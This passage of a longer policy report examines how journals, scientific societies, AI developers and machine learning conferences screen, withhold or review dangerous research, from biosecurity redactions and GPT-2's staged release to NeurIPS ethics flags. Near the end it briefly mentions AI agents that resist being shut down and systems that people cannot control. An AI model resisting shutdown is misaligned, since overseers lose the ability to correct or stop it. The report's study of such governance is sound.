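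Blue and Hogan criticize FLI's approach more generally, saying that the principles and the pause letter promoted longtermism, a philosophy concerned with the distant future, while limiting public participation and strengthening industry's control over AI policy. This criticism fits the principles better than the letter. Industry leaders helped shape the principles at a closed meeting and signed up to voluntary terms. The letter asked the same industry to stop its most valuable work, and governments to step in if it refused.

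### Societies and their members

Most of the signatories acted as individuals. In April 2023, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI, including Horvitz and Selman, published a separate letter in which they recognised risks from AI and called for broader cooperation but did not ask for a pause.

For a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel convened by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, surveyed the field and received 475 responses. About 70% of those who answered the relevant question opposed halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence until full safety and control mechanisms existed. Most respondents also thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce such intelligence, so some may have changed their minds since. But a society can hardly call for a halt on behalf of members who hold these views.

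Other societies have focused on how people design and use AI. In its 2023 principles for generative AI, ACM's US policy committee called for limits on deployment where needed to minimise harm. IEEE, the engineers' society, published a standard in 2021 for addressing ethical concerns when designing a system. Neither document would stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model.

Members can also press a society to speak. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and stated that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argued that mathematicians could judge the speed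 of progress for themselves and so answer people who dismissed the warnings as company hype. Terence Tao, one of the world's most famous mathematicians, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry.

### The mathematicians and OpenAI

The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which was published on 2 June. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University and eight months of drafting and consultation, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Its working group was mainly concerned about damage to mathematics from unreliable proofs, missing credit for earlier work, and companies choosing which questions matter. The group also mentioned warfare and mass surveillance, and advised mathematicians to withdraw from harmful work if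 necessary.

The group asked companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other. It wanted results to be peer reviewed, not just announced in press releases, and it opposed training AI on mathematicians' work without consent. It acknowledged that mathematicians had no recognised role in corporate decisions.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark was harming the discipline. They argued that a solved problem matters mainly as a sign of new understanding, and that a rush of machine-made answers could destroy how people learn from one another. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted not having time to consult as widely as the Leiden group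 had. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, points out that Tao signed the declaration a few months after appearing in a promotional video for OpenAI.

The declaration gathered over 7,000 signatures in a week, although the medallists had made no precise demand and threatened no penalty. Some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections would not age well, because ideas of what counts as understanding or proof had changed before. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explained in his own post why he had not signed.

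OpenAI nevertheless responded quickly. It approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, and they and the company agreed to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers; Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' declaration; and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that OpenAI's response to the declaration had originally prompted the group's creation. This is unusually direct evidence that a declaration affected a company, though OpenAI also had its own reason to seek advice because it had many unpublished results to release.

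On 29 September the group published recommendations, drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. A week later OpenAI released its results, and in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* the company said that it had drawn on the group's advice. It followed some of the recommendations much more closely than others:

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Said it was important to continue, and that it was working to release the model |
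| Put results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on the website GitHub, while exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the cost for each result | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
| Have a computer check the proofs as far as possible | Did so for many, and promised more |
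| Disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, with independent non-profits choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request to stop testing, the only one of its requests that OpenAI plainly turned down. That request would have restricted the research itself, while the others mostly concerned how to publish it. Ten days after the release, OpenAI pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

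Mathematicians had some leverage because OpenAI wanted them to take its results seriously. The medallists had pointed out that ideas from AI would never become "fully alive" unless willing mathematicians developed them. But once a computer can check proofs, a company needs mathematicians less for that, so their leverage comes more from helping people understand a result than from confirming that it is correct.

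The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a new organisation launched the same week as the declaration, did urge mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). It accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central point and described the release of over 700 files as "a demonstration of power". Unlike the KAIST signatories, it did not say what would end the boycott. Mathematicians disagreed about withdrawing. Two weeks later, 32 of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended, among other things, sustained partnerships with industry, with mathematicians guiding the work.

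## What journals and AI developers have withheld from publication

The mathematicians who advised OpenAI wanted it to publish more about its results, but researchers may have to publish less when a result is dangerous. Editors in biology have had rules for such cases since 2003.

The rules followed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. ASM, the microbiologists' society, urged the National Academy of Sciences to bring publishers, scientists and security experts together. They met in Washington on 9 January 2003, and the next day a separate group discussed what journals should do. The resulting *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) had 32 signatories. About half were journal editors, including those of Science and Nature, and the rest included government officials and scientists. Two of the scientists, Eckard Wimmer and Ariella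 Rosengard, had themselves recently published work that caused alarm.

Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information was too useful to terrorists to publish, although they could not define it with lists. If an editor decided that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, the paper "should be modified, or not be published". The signatories also promised to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the work. These aims conflict because anyone could use the details scientists need to check an experiment to copy it.

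### How screening works

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has one of the most elaborate procedures for screening manuscripts for possible misuse. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how its 16 journals do this. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of agents on a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and people assess it using a set of questions about misuse. According to Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, ASM's review forms have checkboxes for such concerns, and a ticked box alerts the editor. The editor-in-chief examines any flagged manuscript and may pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board. As of February 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over such concerns,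 though it had published some with an accompanying editorial.

Science and PNAS, the journal of the National Academy of Sciences, ask authors to say whether their work might be of concern. Authors understand their experiments best, but they also have the most to lose from a delay.

For years most journals had no procedure. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) describes a survey that the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues sent to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that responded, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. More recently, Hurst and Bobier found relevant policies at roughly half of the top life-science journals and 22% of the top AI journals. The life-science figure may reflect real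 growth, but leading journals are also more likely to have policies than randomly chosen ones.

### What the screeners found

Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, collected the results of screening by journals and funders. The table combines his figures, from *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014), with two reviews at NIH that Holtcamp describes.

| What was screened | Number | Singled out | Outcome |
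|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts sent to ASM journals after the 2003 statement | 16,000 | 3, for extra biosecurity review | None refused |
| Biology submissions to the Nature Publishing Group, 2005–08 | 74,000 | 28, as having dual-use potential | None refused for this reason |
| Wellcome Trust grant proposals, to the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | None judged a concern on balance |
| Wellcome Trust grant applications, 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | Both turned down on scientific merit |
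| Documents registering research with NIH's own biosafety committee, 2004–08 | 734 | 1.6%, at a first screening | None found to be readily usable for public harm |
| Annual progress summaries sent to NIH, 2009 | 3,444 | 2.9%, at a first screening | Not given |

ASM sent about one manuscript in 5,300 for extra review, and the Nature group flagged about one in 2,600.

### Why the numbers are so low

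Perhaps very little research is dangerous, and the NIH reviews give this some support. Their first screenings flagged far more than the journals did, but when reviewers looked closely at the dozen or so registration documents, they found nothing that anyone could readily use to harm the public. This closer review is the fair comparison for ASM's three manuscripts, which were those that needed a second look. But the US government increased biodefence spending by billions of dollars after 2001. As Rappert points out, much of that money went to the work most likely to raise concern, so one would expect more than a handful of cases.

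Authors may also censor themselves before they submit a paper. In a 2007 survey of life scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism, for example by changing what they studied, whom they worked with, or what they communicated. Only 16% of those surveyed responded, and worried scientists were probably more likely to do so. But even if nobody else had changed anything, the share would be almost 3% (one sixth of 16%). These figures count scientists rather than manuscripts, so they don't translate directly into missing papers, but they do suggest that some caution never shows up in journals' records.

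Rappert gives the fullest account of the third possibility, that screening cannot detect the danger. Screening often depends on scientists to recognise a risk, and many studies have found that few of them think about misuse. Screeners also judge one paper at a time. A single paper usually adds little to what is already public, so its authors can nearly always reply that earlier work pointed the same way. For example, when researchers rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, they completed a long series of funded and published projects, and the journals had to decide only about the last step.

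Even a well-informed reviewer then finds the risk almost impossible to estimate, because it depends on who might use the result, when, for what kind of weapon, and against what defences. But reviewers usually assume that research is beneficial. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, allows editors to decline or retract a paper whose risks outweigh its benefits, but the publisher expects this "only very rarely".

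This presumption probably explains the lack of refusals better than the lack of flags. An editor who assumes that a paper is beneficial and requires evidence of harm to refuse it will refuse hardly any papers. The Nature group did identify 28 submissions with dual-use potential, but it either published each one or rejected it for other reasons.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They found 2,361 keyword matches and used a language model to score the 1,000 most recent. The model flagged 232 on at least one criterion, and 114 on criteria for dual-use research of concern. If it flagged the other keyword matches at the same rate, about one in 200 of all the preprints would be flagged on the dual-use criteria. That is more than ten times the rate at the Nature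 group, but this screen was much more sensitive.

The language model had no access to the methods sections, and its scores for many criteria varied a good deal when it repeated the task. No large panel of experts checked its flags, and one flagged preprint was about how bat coronaviruses spread to new hosts, an ordinary question in public health. The results therefore do not establish that journals miss nine dangerous papers in ten. To measure what screening misses, a journal would have to give experts a random sample of the papers it had passed, and none seems to have published such a test.

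### Papers that editors did hold back

Journals have refused papers on biosecurity grounds, but rarely. ASM's editors cited a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had refused a paper on those grounds alone. In reply, Nightingale recalled in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* that an editor had told a 2008 meeting that her journal had rejected two. One concerned a way to confound tests for smallpox virus, and the other modelled airborne anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper's author had refused to change it to the editor's satisfaction and later published it elsewhere, so the rejection delayed the information's release but did not prevent it.

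*Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have also persuaded authors, on several occasions, to remove or alter details. These agreements are usually not made public, so the published record probably understates how much journals withhold.

The best-known success came in October 2013, when two papers in the Journal of Infectious Diseases announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise. The researchers raised the security problem themselves and consulted several federal agencies. The journal then waived its rule that authors must deposit gene sequences in public databases, and the papers left out the sequence, which would help a skilled person make the toxin. The researchers planned to release the sequence once there was an antitoxin.

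Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, praised the decision and said they knew of no earlier redaction for security reasons in the life sciences. But they asked how other scientists would confirm the work, who would count as a responsible scientist, who would preserve the data, and when the secrecy would end. The plan to redact the H5N1 flu papers had failed over a similar problem, because no agency was willing to distribute the missing details.

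Another team published the genome of the toxin-producing strain in 2014. In 2015 Maslanka and colleagues reported, in the same journal, that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The researchers who withheld the sequence had acted reasonably on what they knew, but their decision had also made it harder for others to find out that the toxin was less dangerous than it looked.

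US policy also makes partial publication awkward. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research is either open or classified unless export controls apply. The botulinum researchers avoided this difficulty by choosing to withhold the sequence themselves.

### GPT-2 and the months it stayed private

The first widely debated decision to withhold an AI model came from a developer rather than a journal. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam. It published a paper and a smaller version of the model, about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

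OpenAI called its plan for GPT-2 a staged release. It would publish larger versions one by one while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. It released the second version in May 2019, a third about half the full size in August, and the complete model on 5 November. Some researchers had dismissed the original announcement as a publicity stunt, and others complained that they could not check the results.

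OpenAI could not stop others from replicating GPT-2. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained his own version and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, partly to support the idea that developers should think before releasing a model. On 20 August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, released one they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that their work was easy to repeat and that a public model would help people develop defences against machine-written text.

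The staged release kept the full model private for almost nine months, but a comparable model became public after just over six. Leahy's decision shows that someone who has no contract with the developer can be persuaded to follow a publication norm. But the norm only works if everyone able to replicate the model follows it, and Gokaslan and Cohen chose not to.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had used the delay to study the risks with several universities. Researchers at Cornell had asked people how credible they found text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the half-size version, which OpenAI had released in August, scored 6.72. Withholding the full model for another two and a half months can't have protected readers much. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output,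 but did not think it was accurate enough to rely on alone.

The lack of known misuse may mean that GPT-2 was too weak to help a propagandist, or that nobody noticed the misuse. Either way, the barrier to building such a model soon fell. By July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, could reproduce one of that size in a day for $672.

### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

After GPT-2, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, consulted researchers about publication. Its 2021 paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* made six recommendations. It advised researchers to disclose more about the possible effects of their work and to discuss them routinely. It advised heads of laboratories to review such effects earlier and commend staff who point out bad ones. It also advised conferences and journals to consider them in peer review and to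 set up a separate process for risky papers. None of the six recommendations covers which results to withhold, or for how long. This made the advice easy to accept, but a researcher with a dangerous model would learn mainly whom to consult.

Companies meanwhile began to withhold much more, for mixed reasons. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety. In May 2024 Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, without the code, and hundreds of scientists protested. The company released the code for academic use that November, but by then other teams had built similar systems.

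Outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer withheld work for safety or to protect its product. A useful sign is whether the developer says what would end the secrecy, since a company protecting its product has no reason to want it to end. The botulinum researchers were waiting for an antitoxin, and OpenAI set out stages for releasing GPT-2.

More than 90 scientists who design proteins with AI signed a set of commitments at its launch in March 2024, including a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. The signatories focused on the point where a computer design becomes a physical molecule and did not try to limit the distribution of AI tools. This suits a field that shares its software freely, because a supplier can refuse an order even after the design tool is public. But the promise binds only those who sign it, and a person planning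 harm would look for a supplier that doesn't check.

### A paper with vetted readers

In October 2025 Science published a paper on weaknesses in those checks and how to repair them. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft wrote it with his colleague Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel, and others from several organisations. They told DNA suppliers about the problem first, so that the suppliers could strengthen their checks before publication. Computer security researchers often do the same when they find a flaw in a program.

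Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. IBBIS sorts this material into tiers by how dangerous it might be. Scientists who want access must state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Biosecurity experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use and protect the material.

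This arrangement addresses most of the questions Casadevall and colleagues raised in 2013. IBBIS decides who gets access, and Microsoft gave it money to store the material indefinitely. The terms allow the material to be released later and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. If IBBIS judges requests fairly, critics of a finding can also obtain the evidence. That access was the main thing missing in the botulinum case.

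Sharma and colleagues propose something similar for high-risk methods across biology, with open summaries of the science. This would be difficult to do at scale. The 2025 arrangement needed a willing journal, a rich sponsor and a specialist organisation to protect the material behind one paper. If only one in 200 of the bioRxiv preprints from the two years Sharma and colleagues searched needed the same treatment, that would be more than 250 preprints.

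### Preprints and rediscovery

Preprints weaken all these arrangements. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) warn in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* that nobody can effectively redact dangerous details once they are on a public server.

Richard Sever, who helped found the preprint server bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv, writes in *The Story behind the Science* (2026) that the servers decline to post papers on making pathogens more dangerous, treating them as "better after peer review." During the pandemic, three outside experts agreed to advise on doubtful cases, but few arose. His account differs from that of Minari, Yoshizawa and Shinomiya (2020), who wrote in *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* that preprints receive no biosecurity scrutiny. Sever has direct knowledge of the process but also an interest in defending it.

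Even so, declining a preprint mostly passes the decision to a journal, and journals almost never refuse. Editors don't want to be the final check either. At the 2008 meeting that Nightingale describes, they asked for somebody to review risky work earlier, starting when it is conceived and funded. An author whom bioRxiv turns away can also use a server with looser screening or a personal website. Publishers and editors discussed alternative routes to publication as one of several vulnerabilities at a World Health Organization meeting in September 2025, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*.

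The problem is still smaller in biology than in machine learning. Sever estimates that only about 12% of biologists post preprints, whereas machine learning researchers do so routinely. A few large servers also host most life-science preprints, so Musunuri and colleagues think careful screening there could achieve a lot.

Rediscovery is harder to deal with because it can happen without a leak. A team that announces a result but hides the method still reveals that the result is possible, which may be the most valuable part. The length of the delay then depends on how many others have the skill and equipment to reproduce it. Reproducing GPT-2 took about six months and a modest budget. It can take much longer in a laboratory science, where people learn many techniques only by practice. Rappert uses this point to dispute the common belief that knowledge can't be controlled once it is out. But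 the same point implies that publishing a method is less dangerous if the method is hard to follow without training.

### Openness and delay as defences

Supporters of openness argue that defenders need the information too and far outnumber attackers. In 2005 the US health department asked PNAS not to publish a study of how a terrorist might poison the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The journal published it anyway and, Holtcamp reports, argued in an editorial that the public should know about the danger and that free inquiry ultimately makes people safer. During the pandemic, manufacturers used published data on mutations to adapt vaccines to new coronavirus variants. Musunuri and colleagues acknowledge this but worry that the same data could help someone engineer a worse virus.

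There is similar evidence from AI. In 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and found that it could detect its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector. They concluded that releasing strong generators would help people defend against them. This holds where the attacking tool also works as a defence. A recipe for a pathogen may help someone design a vaccine, but people would not be protected until the vaccine was made and given to them.

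Delaying publication helps only if defenders can finish their work before the planned secrecy ends or someone else finds or leaks the result, whichever comes first. The DNA suppliers needed to update their screening and could do so before publication. A vaccine against a newly dangerous virus might take years to develop and distribute, so withholding the instructions for making the virus for six months would achieve little by itself. The information could remain dangerous long after the researchers had lost interest in keeping it secret.

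## What ethics review at machine learning conferences has flagged and refused

Machine learning conferences, like biology journals, refuse very few papers because of the harm they might do, but the conferences look for a wider range of harms. In 2021, NeurIPS also measured whether two separate groups of reviewers would worry about the same papers, which no journal seems to have done.

### From an impact statement to a code

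In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and 11 colleagues proposed on an ACM blog that peer reviewers should expect papers to discuss likely harms as well as benefits. They wrote that researchers could no longer "simply assume" that their work would do more good than harm. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* still quoted the line.

NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020, when it required authors to include an impact statement. They had to cover both good and bad effects, though those working on very theoretical topics could write that the question did not apply. The organisers also warned in the call for papers that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", as quoted in the online discussion *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. Their examples were work that created or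 reinforced unfair bias and work whose primary purpose was harm or injury. According to Prunkl and colleagues, a poor impact statement was not enough by itself to get a paper rejected. Reviewers only had to check whether authors had addressed the subject adequately.

The separate statement lasted one year. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist that also covers matters such as reproducibility, and authors may now discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper. NeurIPS introduced a provisional code of ethics in 2022 and, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), adopted it in April 2023. ICLR already had a code by 2020, and ICML adapted its guidelines from the NeurIPS code.

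### What a flag sets off in 2026

The NeurIPS review form lists eight kinds of major concern, including improper research on human subjects, safety and security, and environmental impact. If a reviewer ticks one, the paper goes to ethics reviewers. NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to assess up to five papers this year, mostly during two weeks in July, and to suggest how authors could reduce the harm. The programme committee then decides. NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that the process was neither disciplinary nor punitive, and that it might lead to rejection only in rare cases where authors had grossly violated the code of ethics.

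NeurIPS tells ordinary reviewers that asking for an ethics review means the paper has potential problems that would justify rejection if confirmed. If a problem is already clear, they should take it straight to the area chair. Examples include a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, which plainly violates the code, and a paper that fails to discuss how others could misuse its method, for which the conference may either ask for a revision or reject the paper. A reviewer who reads only these instructions could reasonably see a flag as an accusation, though ethics reviewers have learned to treat it as a request for advice.

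Ethical problems can also count against a paper that nobody has flagged. Reviewers at both NeurIPS and ICML may give the lowest score to a paper with unaddressed ethical problems, and should not give it either of the two highest. A rejection on these grounds looks like any other, so the published counts of ethics rejections probably miss some.

ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, and to discuss them thoughtfully. Reviewers who flag a paper must explain their concerns in detail. Suspected plagiarism and fraud go to the programme chairs instead of the ethics reviewers.

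ICLR's ethics statement is optional, both for the 2026 conference and in the guidelines for 2027. The organisers encourage reviewers to raise possible violations of ICLR's code of ethics. They reserve the right to refuse work at any point if it violates the code, although they describe the code as principles that are not meant to be prescriptive.

### What the conferences found

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) has the fullest results. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the following year, and ICLR published figures for its 2023 conference.

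| Conference | Papers flagged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020, pilot | 13 forwarded to ethics advisers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 1 rejected on ethical grounds, 8 accepted on conditions |
| NeurIPS 2021, datasets track | 10 | 1 rejected, partly on ethical grounds |
| NeurIPS 2022, main track | 419 | 103 had no apparent ethical issue; rejections not given |
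| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 | 31 had confirmed issues, 4 of them severe; final decisions not given |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 accepted on conditions; no rejections on ethical grounds |

The pilot looks by far the strictest partly because its advisers saw only flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews. In 2021 the organisers sent all flagged papers for ethics review, including those heading for rejection anyway, so that every author could benefit from the feedback. NeurIPS accepted 16% of the flagged papers that year, or about 42. If the paper it refused on ethical grounds was otherwise good enough, ethics review stopped or set conditions on 9 of about 43 acceptable papers, compared with 11 of 13 in the pilot. Reviewers probably also flagged many more papers with little wrong with them in 2021 than in the pilot.

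Ethics reviewers mostly flagged concrete problems. Bengio and colleagues mention datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons, signs that researchers had mistreated crowd workers, studies of people without a review board's approval, and attacks on publicly deployed systems that the authors had not properly disclosed to the operators before publication. In many cases the reviewers asked only for more discussion in the paper, but in others they wanted a different dataset, further experiments, or limits on access to the code.

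All eight conditionally accepted papers eventually appeared at the conference. Organisers rejected the ninth because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. So NeurIPS might have published the only main-track paper it refused on ethical grounds in 2021 if there had been more time. Something similar seems true of other years, since NeurIPS says that when it rejected papers for gross violations, it gave their authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

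In 2022 a faulty form wasted much of the effort. Reviewers could tick a category of concern but could not add a reason, and 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no category ticked either. The ethics chairs had to check these by hand and found no apparent issue in 103. The datasets track produced fewer flags but more serious ones. Of the 31 papers with confirmed problems, the ethics chairs judged the problems minor in 2, serious in 25, and severe enough in 4 to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track's own chairs made the final decisions.

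In 2023, ICLR's programme chairs sorted the 190 flagged papers themselves and sent the harder ones to an ethics committee, which discussed at least 20 in detail. Papers with an average review score above 4.5 out of 10 got priority, since most of the others would be rejected anyway. Five authors or teams had to satisfy the committee before their papers could be accepted. The remaining papers either raised no serious ethical concern after discussion or were too weak technically to be accepted.

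### One set of papers, two committees

These counts depend on which papers reviewers choose to flag, and at NeurIPS 2021 two sets of reviewers rarely flagged the same ones. The conference gave 882 submissions to two independent committees to see how often their decisions matched. Reviewers of the original copies flagged 23 papers and reviewers of the duplicates flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

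If both groups had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 of a paper. The actual overlap was three, about five times as many, and chance alone would produce three or more only about 2% of the time. The flags therefore probably carry some information.

The two groups agreed little about which papers to flag. Of the 23 papers the first group flagged, the second group flagged three (13%). Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.11.

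The same numbers allow a very rough estimate of how many papers might attract a flag. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method suggests that one committee or another might have flagged about 169 of the 882 papers (23 × 22 / 3), or nearly one in five. The true figure could be far from this because both committees flagged only three of the same papers. The method also assumes that all such papers were equally likely to draw a flag, which is surely false.

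Not all 169 papers would have deserved a flag from the second committee. In 2021, two ethics reviewers assessed each of 202 flagged papers. The percentages that Bengio and colleagues published imply that both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of these papers, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed about the remaining 26%. Some technical reviewers had raised an ethics flag because a paper presented its results badly. Part of the inconsistency between committees also arose because specialists themselves disagreed about what an ethical issue is.

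Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for terms connected with surveillance and with generating faces or voices, and found papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not. They recommended that future chairs run such searches early and systematically. The searches would help find known problems that have a recognisable vocabulary, but would be less useful for a paper like Anna's, an invented example in which a voice-cloning system is described as a general speech model.

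Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies that found institutional review boards also vary widely in their decisions, even though they have far more experience and a narrower task than machine learning reviewers. But at NeurIPS in 2021, more than one reviewer flagged only 8 of the 9,122 submissions, so whether a paper got an ethics review normally depended on one person's judgement.

### Risks that the categories leave out

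The concerns flagged in 2021 were about familiar harms. Reviewers flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications, 51 for privacy and security, 47 for research integrity, 34 for bias, 30 for research practice, 28 for legal compliance and 22 for inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms. The ethics reviewers' expertise also leaned toward familiar harms, with 92 of the 105 having expertise in discrimination and bias and only 13 in legal compliance.

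By 2026 AI researchers had other dangers to worry about, including models that could help someone make a weapon, systems that people cannot reliably control, and AI that improves itself. None of the three conferences names dangerous capabilities, loss of control or self-improvement in its code or among its categories of concern. Some of their wording comes fairly close:

| Conference | Nearest wording in the rules |
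|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Uses that could injure or kill people; serious accidents when others deploy a system; safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse |
| ICML | Weapons, as an example of an application connected with human rights; AI practices that the European Union has banned |
| ICLR | "Emergent properties" of systems; a duty to report signs of "system risks" that might result in harm |

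NeurIPS has gone further in its guidance for reviewers. Its home page, *2026 Conference*, still links to the 2023 guidelines as the conference's code of ethics. They include a principle called "Governable AI", under which people should be able to disengage or switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Reviewers should also consider whether authors have thought about deception and unintended consequences, and the guidelines mention that methods for discovering drugs can help design biochemical weapons. A conscientious reviewer could use these passages to flag a paper on an agent that resists being shut down. They would be less help with a paper on a better way for AI to train its successors, because the principle applies to deployed systems and the worry here is about what happens in the laboratory.

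ICML's organisers accept that some risks, particularly from general-purpose methods that people apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways", may be outside the reasonable scope of a paper, and that authors need not address them fully. This sensibly protects somebody who has proved a theorem about optimisation. But the developers of a self-improving system could also call its dangers speculative, and reviewers would have little basis in the rules for objecting.

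In 2023 ICLR's sorting rules had a similar effect. A flagged paper on technology with potential ethical biases, such as a large language model, went to the ethics committee only if there was deployment or immediate harm. The programme chairs handled the rest. This was practical and saved the committee's time, but the most serious risks from a new method tend to be neither immediate nor tied to a deployed product.

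The rules are also old. ICLR planned to review its code of ethics every year at first, but the published version lists the last review as August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

An accident at NeurIPS in 2021 suggests that the wording of the ethics form affects what reviewers flag. The organisers had listed plagiarism on the form by mistake, although ethics reviewers were not supposed to handle it. Reviewers flagged 47 papers for research integrity, and Bengio and colleagues thought the mistaken example was probably why plagiarism cases reached ethics review. If so, a box for dangerous capabilities would probably prompt flags too, even though reviewers can already flag anything alarming under "safety and security" at NeurIPS or "other" at ICML. The ethics reviewers would then need specialists who could assess the flagged papers.

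The conferences also welcome research on some of these subjects. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals for 2026. The accepted workshops include a "Workshop for Autonomous Machine Learning Research", one on agents that manage other agents, and one on self-evolving search for robust AI systems (NeurIPS, 2026). The titles do not show that any of the work is dangerous, and NeurIPS also accepted workshops on agent security and on verifying agents. It asked reviewers to consider the proposals' scientific merit and "broader impacts". The criteria it then listed included potential for high impact, originality and the quality of the speakers, but not possible harms.

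Workshops can also give researchers a place to discuss what the review form leaves out. The AI for Peace Workshop's organisers wrote in a proposal to ICLR that the main machine learning conferences had no formal space for researchers to discuss the weaponisation of their own work. A workshop of that name is on the NeurIPS programme in Paris this month.

### Educating authors or stopping papers

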